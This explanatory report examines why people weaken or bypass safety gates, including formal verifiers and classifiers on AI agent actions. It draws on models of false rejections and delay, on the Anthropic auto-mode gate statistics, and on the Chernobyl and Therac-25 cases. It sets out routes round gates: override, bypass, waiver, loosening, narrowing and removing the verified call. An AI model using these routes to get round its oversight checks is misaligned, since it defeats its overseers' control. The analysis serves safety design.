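# Pressure to bypass or weaken safety gates when they block useful work

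## What a safety gate is and how it gets weakened

A safety gate is a check that an action or output must pass before it takes effect. Examples include the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open, the review that clears a rocket for launch, and a filter that scans an AI model's answer before the user sees it. Most gates sometimes block harmless work. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example from an experiment in which two language models checked actions proposed by AI agents (models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions). In a pilot run, both checkers treated any version change as a failure, even if it was harmless. Before the main experiment, the researchers rewrote the checkers' instructions to say that a version difference alone is not a reason to reject.

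That repair was sensible because the rule was wrong. But when a gate blocks harmless work, the people who need the work done sometimes change the gate even though the rule was right. The two situations can look much alike to the people involved.

A gate can make two kinds of error. It can block a safe output or action, which is a false rejection (usually called a false alarm for warnings and alarms), or let an unsafe one through, which is a missed hazard. Some gates are interlocks, devices that physically or logically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state, like the oven's door switch. Others only warn or ask a person to approve. These are prone to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings and approval requests after many that needed no action. In an organisation, the gate may be a person with a safety veto, the power to stop an action on safety grounds regardless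 of who wants it to proceed. That person often faces a schedule owner, the person or unit whose superiors check whether work arrives on time and within budget.

A formal gate admits an output only if a program has checked it against a written specification, by proof or exact rule. The two language models in the pilot run are not formal gates, because their verdicts depended on how a model interpreted its instructions. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a formal gate in aircraft design. An AI system writes a program that generates the shape of a wing spar, a deterministic test measures the geometry, and the design goes forward only if it passes.

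### The gatekeeper proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for formal gates. It starts by arguing that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Their alternative has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including what the modellers are unsure about. The safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. The verifier looks for a proof that the AI system's output satisfies the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability of a violation. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it, so the AI system itself can remain a black box.

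DNA synthesis is one example. An AI system proposes a sequence. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification sets a conservative limit on the risk of harmful use. If the verifier can establish that the sequence stays under the limit, the synthesiser makes it. Much of the plan's appeal is that an untrusted AI system can do the work of finding a proof, which may take enormous effort, while a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it.

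Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the world model limit the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. One remedy they suggest is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before the next, which makes the guarantee more reliable but means the system must pass the gate more often.

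The design deliberately allows some false rejections. Where the world model is uncertain, it should, if feasible, err on the side of including bad possibilities. One of the paper's options for writing a specification is to use conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so the gate blocks any safe output that doesn't meet them.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A formal checker can return three verdicts. It may prove that the property holds, or refute it, for instance by finding a run of the program that breaks the rule. Or it may reach the limit of its time, memory or rules having done neither, which is the unknown verdict. A gate has only two positions, though, so its designers must decide in advance what an unknown verdict does. If it opens the gate, hazards can get through. If it closes the gate, safe outputs get stuck. (The same choice arises when the gate itself breaks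 down: a fail-open gate then lets everything through, and a fail-closed gate blocks everything.)

A better checker can shrink the unknown category but not eliminate it. A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe output, and complete if it approves every safe one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm placed between a language model and a computer can be both sound and complete for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs defined by behaviour. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works through the case of a program that must never perform some forbidden action.

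A sound checker, one that never approves an unsafe program, must leave some safe programs without a proof, however long it searches. This follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given machine will ever stop. For any machine $M$ and input $w$, we can write a program that simulates $M$ on $w$ and performs the forbidden action only if the simulation stops. This program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever on $w$. If a sound checker could eventually prove every safe program safe, it would confirm every case in which a machine runs forever. Simulation confirms every case in which a machine stops. Running the two side by side would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

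Such programs can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle's example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. He also shows how to defeat any particular checker by writing a program that searches for that checker's certificate of the program's own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds it. A sound checker can never issue that certificate, so the program never acts and is safe, though the checker cannot prove it.

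If every program has a time limit of $T$ steps, a checker can run it for $T$ steps and watch. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly $T$ steps on some programs, so a faster one must sometimes abstain or err. In the worst case, then, a sound gate either makes people wait or rejects some safe work.

The theorem doesn't give a rate for how often this happens. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the hard cases are rare unless somebody writes programs to defeat the checker. Among all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a toy language, methods that never erred certified 98.2 percent for safety. Real formal gates reject work for more ordinary reasons, such as short time limits and crude rules, and their measured rejection rates vary widely. The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the Linux kernel, admits only programs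 it can prove safe.

A gate does not have to admit every safe output to be useful. Write $P$ for the set of safe outputs, $A$ for those the gate admits, and $O$ for those it is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle's condition for a satisfactory gate is

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Rejecting a safe program that nobody needs harms no one. Let $O$ be the set of safe outputs that people's work depends on. The pressure on a gate comes from the part of $O$ outside $A$, which the gate blocks even though those outputs are safe and needed. That part can grow even if the checker stays the same, because people find new uses for the system behind it.

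### Five ways to weaken a gate

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* treats incompleteness in a verifier as tolerable. A sound verifier may reject correct work "at a cost in efficiency, not assurance", rejected items go to a fallback, and the developers should report the acceptance rate. This is right about the verifier, but it leaves out the people whose work becomes less efficient, some of whom have the power to change the gate. They can weaken it in at least five ways, which the table illustrates with an imaginary laboratory whose DNA synthesiser sits behind a formal gate.

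| Way | What people do | At the imaginary laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Let one blocked item through | A manager releases an order on which the verifier returned "unknown" |
| Bypass | Switch the gate off or take a route that avoids it | A researcher sends the order to an older machine that has no gate |
| Waiver | Record permission to proceed although a required check has not been met | The safety office signs off a month of orders while the verifier is out of service |
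| Loosening | Change the gate's rules or threshold so that it blocks less | After complaints, the laboratory raises the permitted risk tenfold |
| Narrowing | Shorten the list of things that must pass through the gate | Short sequences no longer need a check |

Narrowing is technically a kind of loosening, since it changes the gate's scope. It has its own row because the verifier still applies the same rules, but to fewer inputs.

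None of these is misconduct by definition. Overriding a false rejection is correct, and the researchers who loosened their checkers' instructions after the pilot run were fixing a mistake. But an "unknown" verdict doesn't show whether the rejection is false. Whoever overrides it has to judge safety on evidence that was not enough for the checker, and often wants to conclude that the work is safe.

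The five ways also leave different evidence. An auditor can count waivers, which are recorded by definition, and any overrides that were logged. A bypass may leave no trace at the gate. After a loosening, the verifier still issues valid certificates, but they certify something weaker. After a narrowing, each certificate means what it did before, but the gate's statistics can look perfect while a growing share of the work never passes through it.

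The central weakness of any formal guarantee is that a proof covers only the outputs that went through the gate. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) shows how much care it takes even to connect a proof to a running system. Its designers used an automated solver to prove, on a model of their gate for AI agents, that the gate refuses when its check fails. They then verified the decision function in the production code, and they can claim the result for the shipped product because the production path calls that function. If a later engineer removed the call, the proof would still be valid, but the function would no longer decide anything. The guarantee therefore depends on whoever controls the code keeping the call in place, even when the gate blocks their work.

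### Whether the cost is bearable

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a safety measure that is costly to implement creates an incentive to disregard it, but they argue that the costs of formal verification can be spread over time. A developer has to pay for a thorough round of tests with each new AI system, whereas good specifications and verification methods, once they exist, should serve later systems at a much lower marginal cost. This is a fair answer to the cost of building a gate, but it does little about false rejections, which recur with each new batch of outputs however old the specification is.

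Critics doubt that even the work needed to build the system will fall far enough. Engineers have proved properties of software, with much skilled labour, but proving what a drone or DNA synthesiser will do in the physical world requires a model of that world. AI has so far helped more with proving theorems than with writing such models. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it matches the proof's description. Critics also object that the plan looks feasible in closed, well-understood domains, while the case for its urgency rests on open ones such as conversation, where nobody knows how to write the specification.

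Defenders largely concede the point about chatbots, but they think the science is good enough to start on power grids, supply chains and much software, and they expect AI tools to speed up the modelling. They add that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if it doesn't give the exact temperature. This seems a good reply on feasibility, but a gate that relies on a coarser model usually approves fewer safe outputs. Defenders give the example of a rule that would block any genetic sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells, and they acknowledge that it would also block some useful gene therapies.

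The largest attempt to act on the proposal has changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, planned to spend £59 million on a "gatekeeper" AI, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA later cancelled the phase that was to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved to verification tools, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". She also remarks that a proof is worth only as much as the parties willing to act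 on it. She means regulators and companies that receive a proof from someone else, but the remark applies equally to the people who run the gate.

This report covers how willing people are to leave a gate in force when it keeps blocking work they believe is harmless, how that pressure would affect a gate that formally checks AI outputs, and which technical and institutional designs would withstand it. The full gatekeeper is still a proposal, so most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Simple models can show when weakening a gate is worthwhile, given their assumptions. Accident and inquiry reports describe in detail how particular gates were weakened or removed, but they are a poor guide to frequency because investigators usually write them after something has gone wrong. Surveys of machine operators and logs from control rooms and hospitals are better on frequency, though a log of overrides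 seldom shows which of them were mistakes. Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms, mostly at low stakes. The records of AI filters and coding agents are the closest match to a formal gate on AI outputs, but they cover only a few years. Benchmarks of formal gates measure how much good work they reject, but not how people would respond. The best evidence on whether a veto holds when the person responsible for the schedule is determined to override it is the history of institutions that have tried to protect one.

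## Why false rejections and delay make bypass attractive

Even an accurate gate blocks mostly harmless work if hazards are rare. Suppose a gate checks 10,000 outputs a day, of which 10 are unsafe. It catches 99 percent of the unsafe outputs, an average of 9.9 a day, but also blocks 5 percent of the safe ones, or about 500, so only about 1.9 percent of the outputs it blocks are unsafe. If its makers cut the false rejection rate to 0.4 percent and kept the same catch rate, it would block about 40 safe outputs a day, and about 20 percent of the outputs it blocked would be unsafe.

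Write $p$ for the share of outputs that are unsafe, $s$ for the share of hazards the gate catches, and $f$ for the share of safe outputs it blocks. The share of blocks that are real hazards, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is

$$v=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

Catching every hazard instead of 99 percent would hardly change $v$. For half the blocks to be real, $f$ has to fall to roughly $p$, which is 0.1 percent for the invented gate. Making the AI system behind the gate safer also lowers the share of blocks that are real. If only one output in 10,000 is unsafe, the gate with 5 percent false rejections still blocks 500 safe outputs a day, and only 0.2 percent of its blocks are real.

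Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of breast cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive once have it, yet even physicians often wrongly put the figure at 80 percent. People whose work passes through a safety gate can learn this from experience, without the calculation, if they find out afterwards which blocks were false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) suggests that judges may have learned to discount "high-risk" flags for violence in this way, which might explain why one risk-assessment tool barely changed how many defendants they detained. This explanation is a conjecture, but the incentive to discount flags that are usually false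 is easy to calculate.

Suppose someone can't tell a false rejection from a real catch. Releasing a safe output gains them $B$, and releasing a hazard costs them $L$. Overriding pays, on average, whenever

$$\frac{L}{B}<\frac{1-v}{v}.$$

At 5 percent false rejections the right-hand side is about 50, and at 0.4 percent it is about 4. So at the first gate, overriding is worthwhile for the person deciding unless a hazard would harm them more than about 50 times as much as a safe output would benefit them. $L$ covers only that person's losses. If the harm would affect strangers or appear years later, overriding can be a good bet for a schedule owner even when it is a terrible one for everyone else.

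### Long tasks

A gate that rejects few safe steps can still interrupt most long tasks. If it blocks 0.4 percent of safe steps, the chance that it stops a safe 200-step task at least once is $1-0.996^{200}$, or 55 percent. If it blocks 5 percent, it would stop such a task about ten times on average. To let 95 percent of safe 200-step tasks run without interruption, the gate could block at most about one safe step in 3,900.

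This assumes that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. If one bad rule blocks every step of a certain kind, the gate interrupts fewer tasks but interrupts those repeatedly. The average number of blocks stays the same, but a small group of people has a strong reason to bypass the gate and knows exactly which rule to blame.

How much each block disrupts the work matters too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a gate with a 0.4 percent false rejection rate for the company's coding agent. Anthropic says this rate would be a serious usability problem on long tasks if each false rejection ended the session. Instead, the agent is told why the action was refused and usually finds another route, so a false rejection leads to one retry. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a customer's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10 percent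 of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as a good result, and it may be, but the count doesn't separate correct refusals from false ones.

### How overrides cancel a strict gate

If people override a share $o$ of the hazards that a gate has caught, the share of all hazards that passes is

$$(1-s)+so.$$

The hypothetical gate misses 1 percent of hazards on its own. If reviewers can't tell hazards from safe items and release half of what the gate blocks, 50.5 percent of hazards get through.

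A looser gate that catches only 95 percent of hazards, but that nobody ever overrides, lets fewer hazards through than the stricter gate once $o$ exceeds $(0.99-0.95)/0.99$, or about 4 percent. Over five days the stricter gate blocks about 2,550 outputs, and if reviewers wrongly release two of them, it no longer stops more hazards than the looser gate.

Loosening a gate does not necessarily make it safer. The comparison assumes that all hazards are equally serious and, more importantly, that people do not override the looser gate. If people override the same share of correct rejections at both gates, the stricter one always lets fewer hazards through. Loosening improves safety only if override rates fall along with false rejections, and by enough to make up for the extra misses. Finding out whether they do requires experiments and logs.

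Selective overriding changes the result substantially. If reviewers release 90 percent of the false rejections but only 2 percent of the correct ones, 3 percent of hazards pass, fewer than at the looser gate, and only about 50 safe outputs a day stay blocked. People seem to treat some approvals more carefully than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans and 3 percent of its single permission requests. However, plans may need more correction, and neither figure shows whether users reject the right plans or requests.

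Selection can also raise the override rate for real hazards above the average for all blocks. At the imaginary laboratory with the DNA synthesiser, for example, the unusual orders might be both the most dangerous and the ones researchers most want. An ordinary log gives only the average, which is almost useless for estimating $o$ when 98 percent of blocks are false.

A bypass obeys the same formula, with $o$ as the share of otherwise catchable hazards that take the route round the gate.

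### Delay

Waiting grows much faster than workload. In the simplest model of a queue, outputs arrive at random, one checker handles them in order, and checking times follow an exponential distribution. If an average check takes time $S$ and the checker is busy a fraction $u$ of the time, an output spends on average

$$\frac{S}{1-u}$$

in waiting and checking together. That is 5 times the checking time at 80 percent load and 20 times at 95 percent.

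Suppose the invented gate runs around the clock. If a check takes 6.9 seconds on average, 10,000 outputs a day keep the gate busy 80 percent of the time, and the average output takes about 35 seconds to get through. If the average check slows by 19 percent, to 8.2 seconds, the gate is busy 95 percent of the time and the average output takes nearly three minutes. At full load, the queue grows without limit.

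Delay rises steeply as a gate nears capacity, so it is tempting to narrow what the gate checks. At 95 percent load, exempting about 16 percent of the outputs brings the load back to 80 percent and cuts the average time by three quarters. Whoever proposes the exemption can point to a large improvement for everyone else, while the hazards missed as a result go unseen.

Formal checkers may have worse queues than this, because some proofs take far longer than others. If the standard deviation of checking times is three times their mean, an output at 80 percent load takes 21 times the average checking time instead of 5. A time limit shortens the queue by turning slow checks into unknown verdicts, but some of those will be false rejections.

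Engineers can reduce an automated verifier's delay by paying for more machines, but human reviewers are harder to add. False rejections cause much of a gate's delay because each one takes up a reviewer's time. At a 5 percent false rejection rate, a reviewer who spends one minute on each of the 509 daily blocks needs about eight and a half hours, so with an eight-hour shift the backlog grows every day. At 0.4 percent, the reviews take 50 minutes.

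### Threshold changes and better checkers

Many gates give each output a risk score and block those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more safe outputs and more hazards, so false rejections fall and missed hazards rise. A better checker distinguishes safe outputs from hazards more accurately, so it can reduce both errors. The invented gate needed a better checker to cut false rejections from 5 to 0.4 percent at the same catch rate, because raising the threshold would have lowered the catch rate too.

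Raising the threshold for a block can make each block more believable, but with diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people when enough of their attributes match a target. Requiring more matches quickly reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but past a certain point the system also misses many of its targets, and its flags become almost certain to be right only when it flags hardly anyone.

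It can be hard to tell whether a change improves a gate or weakens it. Anthropic's gate first runs a fast filter that errs toward blocking, then has a model reason about whatever the filter flagged. The second stage cut false rejections from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on a set of only 52 real dangerous actions, and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

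Those figures don't show whether the second stage makes the gate a better checker or only changes its threshold. To tell, one would need the miss rate of the fast filter tuned to 0.4 percent false rejections, which Anthropic does not give. Either way, the difference is large for the person reading a block. At the invented gate's hazard rate, about one in ninety of the fast filter's blocks would catch a real hazard, compared with one in six for the full gate.

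If a formal gate is sound, its designers can also let the checker search longer, which can turn some unknown verdicts into proofs without admitting anything that violates the specification. The longer search causes delay. Weakening the specification produces extra approvals without that delay but adds risk, and when a deadline is close, it is likely to look like a better choice than it is.

### Drift toward the boundary

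The calculations so far treat each decision separately. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tries to explain how individually sensible decisions can add up to a dangerous way of working. He pictures an organisation's practice as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer acceptably safe beyond the third.

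Managers push practice away from bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to save effort. Because conditions change from day to day, people constantly try small variations and learn which are cheaper or easier. Both pressures are likely to move practice toward the third boundary unless something counters them. A safety campaign can counter them, but only while it lasts.

Extra layers of protection can hide a drift towards unsafe practice. When someone weakens one of several defences, nothing visible happens because the others still hold. How far a person can safely go therefore depends on what people elsewhere have done to their own defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments and companies, each trying to keep costs down, made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and schedules, and nobody at work could easily see how those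 decisions combined. After a long run without harm, an organisation can also come to accept a deviation it once thought dangerous, a process known as normalisation of deviance.

Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, so adding a large margin to a gate may not work for long. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it, which he argued could be safer than an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. This is plausible for a ship's captain, who can learn how a vessel handles, but less convincing for a hazard that nobody can safely practise with.

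The model is hard to test. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going Solid*, call it descriptive rather than normative, and Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the diagram doesn't specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries are. He tried to fill these gaps for software that repeats failed requests. A policy sets a limit $\rho$ on the share of attempts that are repeats, and the actual share is $r$. The margin is $m=\rho-r$, so any change in it splits into two parts:

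$$\Delta m=\Delta\rho-\Delta r.$$

In one of Krasnovsky's comparisons, two runs had the same share of repeats, 16.7 percent, under a limit of 50 percent. A snapshot would not show that one had fallen to that level and the other had risen to it. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20 percent in the second run, the system was close to its boundary although its behaviour had not changed. Separating changes in the limit from changes in behaviour is also useful for a gate, since an organisation that raises its permitted risk gains margin on paper even while its work gets riskier. But Krasnovsky's limits were administrative, he has not shown that his measurements predict failures, and he does not cover organisational pressure.

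### Efficiency and thoroughness

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues in *The ETTO Principle* (2009) that people and organisations constantly trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against what they spend doing it. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). People and organisations favour efficiency when output is the main concern and thoroughness when safety is. They can't maximise both, and every activity needs a minimum of each to succeed.

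One solution Hollnagel offers is to insist on thoroughness where work passes between parts of a system, if that transition is critical to both productivity and safety. He doesn't recommend that everyone be more thorough, because that would severely reduce productivity without necessarily improving safety, as happens when staff protest by following every rule to the letter. A gate on the order to a DNA synthesiser fits this advice better than a gate on every step of the research behind it.

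Hollnagel writes that a machine trades thoroughness for efficiency only if its designers build that trade-off in, and that it then follows an algorithm rather than a rule of thumb. A formal checker will not skip a proof because a deadline is close. Its designers set the trade-off through its time limit and specification, but the people who can change those settings still make the trade-off themselves.

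Researchers can easily fit the principle to whatever people do, by attributing careful checking to a dominant concern for safety and corner-cutting to a dominant concern for output. To test it, they would have to measure the pressure independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### The defence of workarounds

Neither Rasmussen nor Hollnagel thinks breaking a rule is necessarily wrong. Rasmussen remarked that workers almost never follow instructions exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures often look rational given the workload. Resilience engineering, the school of safety research Hollnagel helped found, goes further and regards such adjustments as a main reason complicated systems work at all.

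In slides from 2021, Hollnagel states that few tasks, if any, succeed unless people adapt procedures and tools to the situation. Time and materials are limited, so the adjustments are approximate. In slides from 2017, he says this variability explains both why everyday clinical work is safe and why it sometimes goes wrong. An organisation that eliminates it may therefore lose the successes along with the failures. He told AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, about a computer system meant to replace hospital secretaries. Managers dismissed nearly all of the secretaries, but the system did not work as promised, and about two years later they had to hire many back. In his account, standardised systems that don't fit a hospital create problems that its staff must then solve.

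Nursing has a large literature on workarounds. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013) counts getting past blocks created by safety mechanisms as a workaround, and finds opinion split over whether workarounds are violations or innovation. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) traces many workarounds to rules that managers write without asking the people who deliver care. These workarounds then complicate a system that the rules were meant to simplify. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team* warns that overregulation inevitably produces more safety violations. That may be true, but violations can rise because there are more rules to break, without patients being worse off.

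*From Threatening Chaos to Temporary Order through a Complex Process of Adaptation*, a study of intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, raises a serious objection from within the same field. It found that good performance relied heavily on individual staff adapting, and it calls this a fragile safety strategy because their efforts can hide the organisation's weaknesses. For instance, a nurse who quietly gets round a bad rule every day may never make the complaint that might have led somebody to fix it.

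The defence applies to AI gates to the extent that the person knows more than the checker. A nurse can often see the patient and judge that a rule doesn't fit. A researcher whose DNA order gets an unknown verdict may have no such advantage over the verifier, and an organisation may have installed the gate for that reason. In such a case, frequent workarounds are good evidence that the gate blocks needed work, but not that the work is safe.

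### What could refute these models

Evidence could show that people don't respond to false rejections and delay in the expected way, and the other models also make predictions that could prove wrong. The base-rate and queue formulas are arithmetic, so no observation can refute them.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | At the same workload, people override more when more of the blocks are false | Override rates stay flat as false rejections rise or fall |
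| Queue | Bypass rises steeply as the checker nears full load | People bypass an idle gate as often as a busy one |
| Rasmussen | Work uses up an added safety margin, and defences decay where nobody notices their loss | Margins last for years under cost pressure with nothing pushing back |
| Hollnagel | With the same gate, a tighter deadline reduces checking and a looser one restores it | Checking doesn't change with the deadline |
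| Resilience engineering | Workarounds gather round rules that fit the work badly, and banning them without repairing the rules makes results worse | Workarounds are just as common round well-fitting rules, or a ban improves safety and costs no output |

A fair test of Rasmussen's prediction would follow many organisations from the start, including those that never have an accident.

*How Work Intensification Relates to Organization-Level Safety Performance* cites several workplace studies that link overload and time pressure to unsafe practices, but this link fits more than one explanation. Rasmussen and Hollnagel would both expect it, and so would a defender of workarounds, since a badly designed rule causes the most trouble when people are short of time. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the deadline and the gate's false rejection rate one at a time.

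## Accident reports: disabled protections at Chernobyl, in the Therac-25 and in Uber's test car

A thorough accident report can establish who removed a protection, why, and whether it would have prevented the harm, although investigators can't vary the deadline and the false rejection rate separately to see the effect of each. In each of three well-known cases (the Chernobyl reactor, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and Uber's self-driving test car), people had removed at least one protection for reasons unrelated to false alarms. The protections that the operators blocked at Chernobyl would probably not have saved the reactor.

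### Chernobyl

On 25 April 1986, the operators of Unit 4 at Chernobyl began reducing the reactor's power for the test that ended in the accident. They were testing a safety feature. If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the turbine would keep generating electricity as it slowed down, and the designers wanted to use that electricity to run the reactor's cooling pumps for a short time. The test was overdue because the plant had put the unit into service in December 1983 without doing it.

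The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote two accounts of the Chernobyl accident. The first, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), relied on Soviet experts, who blamed the operators. The second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), drew on six more years of analysis and two further Soviet reports, and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

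At 14:00 on 25 April, the operators disconnected the emergency core cooling system, which sends water into the reactor's cooling circuit if a pipe breaks. The test plan called for this because the engineers expected the test to activate the system falsely. Nuclear Engineering International also gives the purpose as preventing false activation. Also at 14:00, the Kiev grid controller asked the plant to postpone the test. The reactor kept running at about half power until 23:10, and the emergency cooling stayed off for the roughly 11 hours until the accident.

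At 00:28, as the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's thermal power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. The test plan called for 700, but they could raise it only to 200 and decided to go ahead anyway. At 00:36 they lowered the steam pressure at which the reactor would shut down automatically, from 55 to 50 kilograms per square centimetre. At 00:43 they blocked the signal that would have shut it down when both turbines stopped. The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency stop button, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and within three seconds the instruments registered a surge in power.

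The button drove the control rods into the reactor. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite below it. When a rod was fully withdrawn, there was water under the graphite. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, and INSAG-7 treats their insertion as probably a decisive factor, though it stresses that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Engineers had discovered the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised design changes, but did not make them.

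In 1986 the group wrote that the blocked turbine signal "would have saved the reactor". By 1992 it thought the signal might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have driven in the same rods. The group also revised several other judgements.

| What the operators did | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | Permissible with the Chief Engineer's approval, which they had; no effect on the accident |
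| Blocked the two-turbine signal | It would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power; the signal might have caused the same destruction |
| Disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | One of three disabled protections | This did not happen |
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | A violation | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Withdrew too many control rods | A violation | A violation, and far more dangerous than the group had realised |

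The Soviet commission whose report INSAG-7 reprints judged the disconnection of the emergency cooling system more strictly. It found that the disconnection violated one section of the operating procedures, although another document allowed the Chief Engineer to switch off the system's automatic start. But it agreed that the disconnection did not affect the accident, because nothing in the accident sequence would have triggered the system.

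The violation that mattered was running the reactor with too low an operating reactivity margin, a measure of how much control-rod capacity was still in the core. The procedures required a shutdown if the margin fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. When the test began it was 8, according to a calculation made afterwards. No automatic protection enforced the limit. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. The operators thought the limit was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and didn't know that falling below it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

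The operators had already run the reactor below the limit for several hours on the morning of 25 April. The Soviet commission assumed that this was deliberate, but it also found that the computer program was leaving 12 rods out of its calculation at the time and that an engineer had noted the fault in the log. So the operators had some reason to think the reading was too low. They seem to have kept running because they distrusted it, though the procedures did not tell them what to do when the calculation was unreliable.

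Chernobyl is poor evidence that false alarms lead people to weaken or bypass safety gates. INSAG-7 contains no sign that the operators blocked protections because they were tired of them, and keeping those protections in force would probably not have prevented the accident. The case is better evidence that an organisation can come to treat bypasses casually. Operators could disable some protections by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed this. INSAG-7 treats the long disconnection of the emergency cooling as a sign that such steps were regarded "rather lightly", both by the staff and in the rules. After the accident, the Soviet authorities reported that they had forbidden bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power and had introduced a two-key system for the bypass.

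The evidence of pressure to get work done is less direct. The reactor stayed at half power for hours at the grid controller's request. The group attributes the operators' later failure to reach the planned test power to that period and the sharp power reduction after it. Running at reduced power lets xenon, which absorbs neutrons, build up in the core, and the operators withdrew more control rods to compensate. They then changed the test conditions on the spot instead of stopping, which the group condemned more strongly than the blocking of any protection. INSAG-7 also describes a regulator too weak to counter pressure for production. How much the operators felt that pressure on the night can only be inferred.

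### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled accelerator that treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a much more intense electron beam at a target. If that beam reached a patient without the target in place, the dose could be enormous. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Only 11 machines were in use, according to Feitelson's slides on the paper.

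The Therac-20, an earlier model, had hardware interlocks that could stop the beam whatever the software did. The designers of the Therac-25 left some of them out before any hospital bought the machine, because they trusted the software to do the job. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the first safety analysis therefore left out the software, even though safety depended almost entirely on it. When problems appeared, the investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and examined only the hardware.

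The hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25 would probably have prevented at least some of the overdoses. The Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the fault was only a nuisance. This is unusually good evidence for an accident report, because it is close to a comparison of the same error with and without the interlocks.

The designers made this decision because they thought a newer protection had made the old interlocks unnecessary. The interlocks had not been raising false alarms or blocking too much good work, and nobody had to override them. The same could happen with a formal gate. Its owners might drop it because the AI system behind it seems reliable, or they might drop cruder protections because the gate has a proof. The second would be risky even if the proof were correct, because a proof that a program meets its specification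 cannot rule out omissions from the specification. Leveson and Turner remark that coding errors made the Therac-25 fairly unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions.

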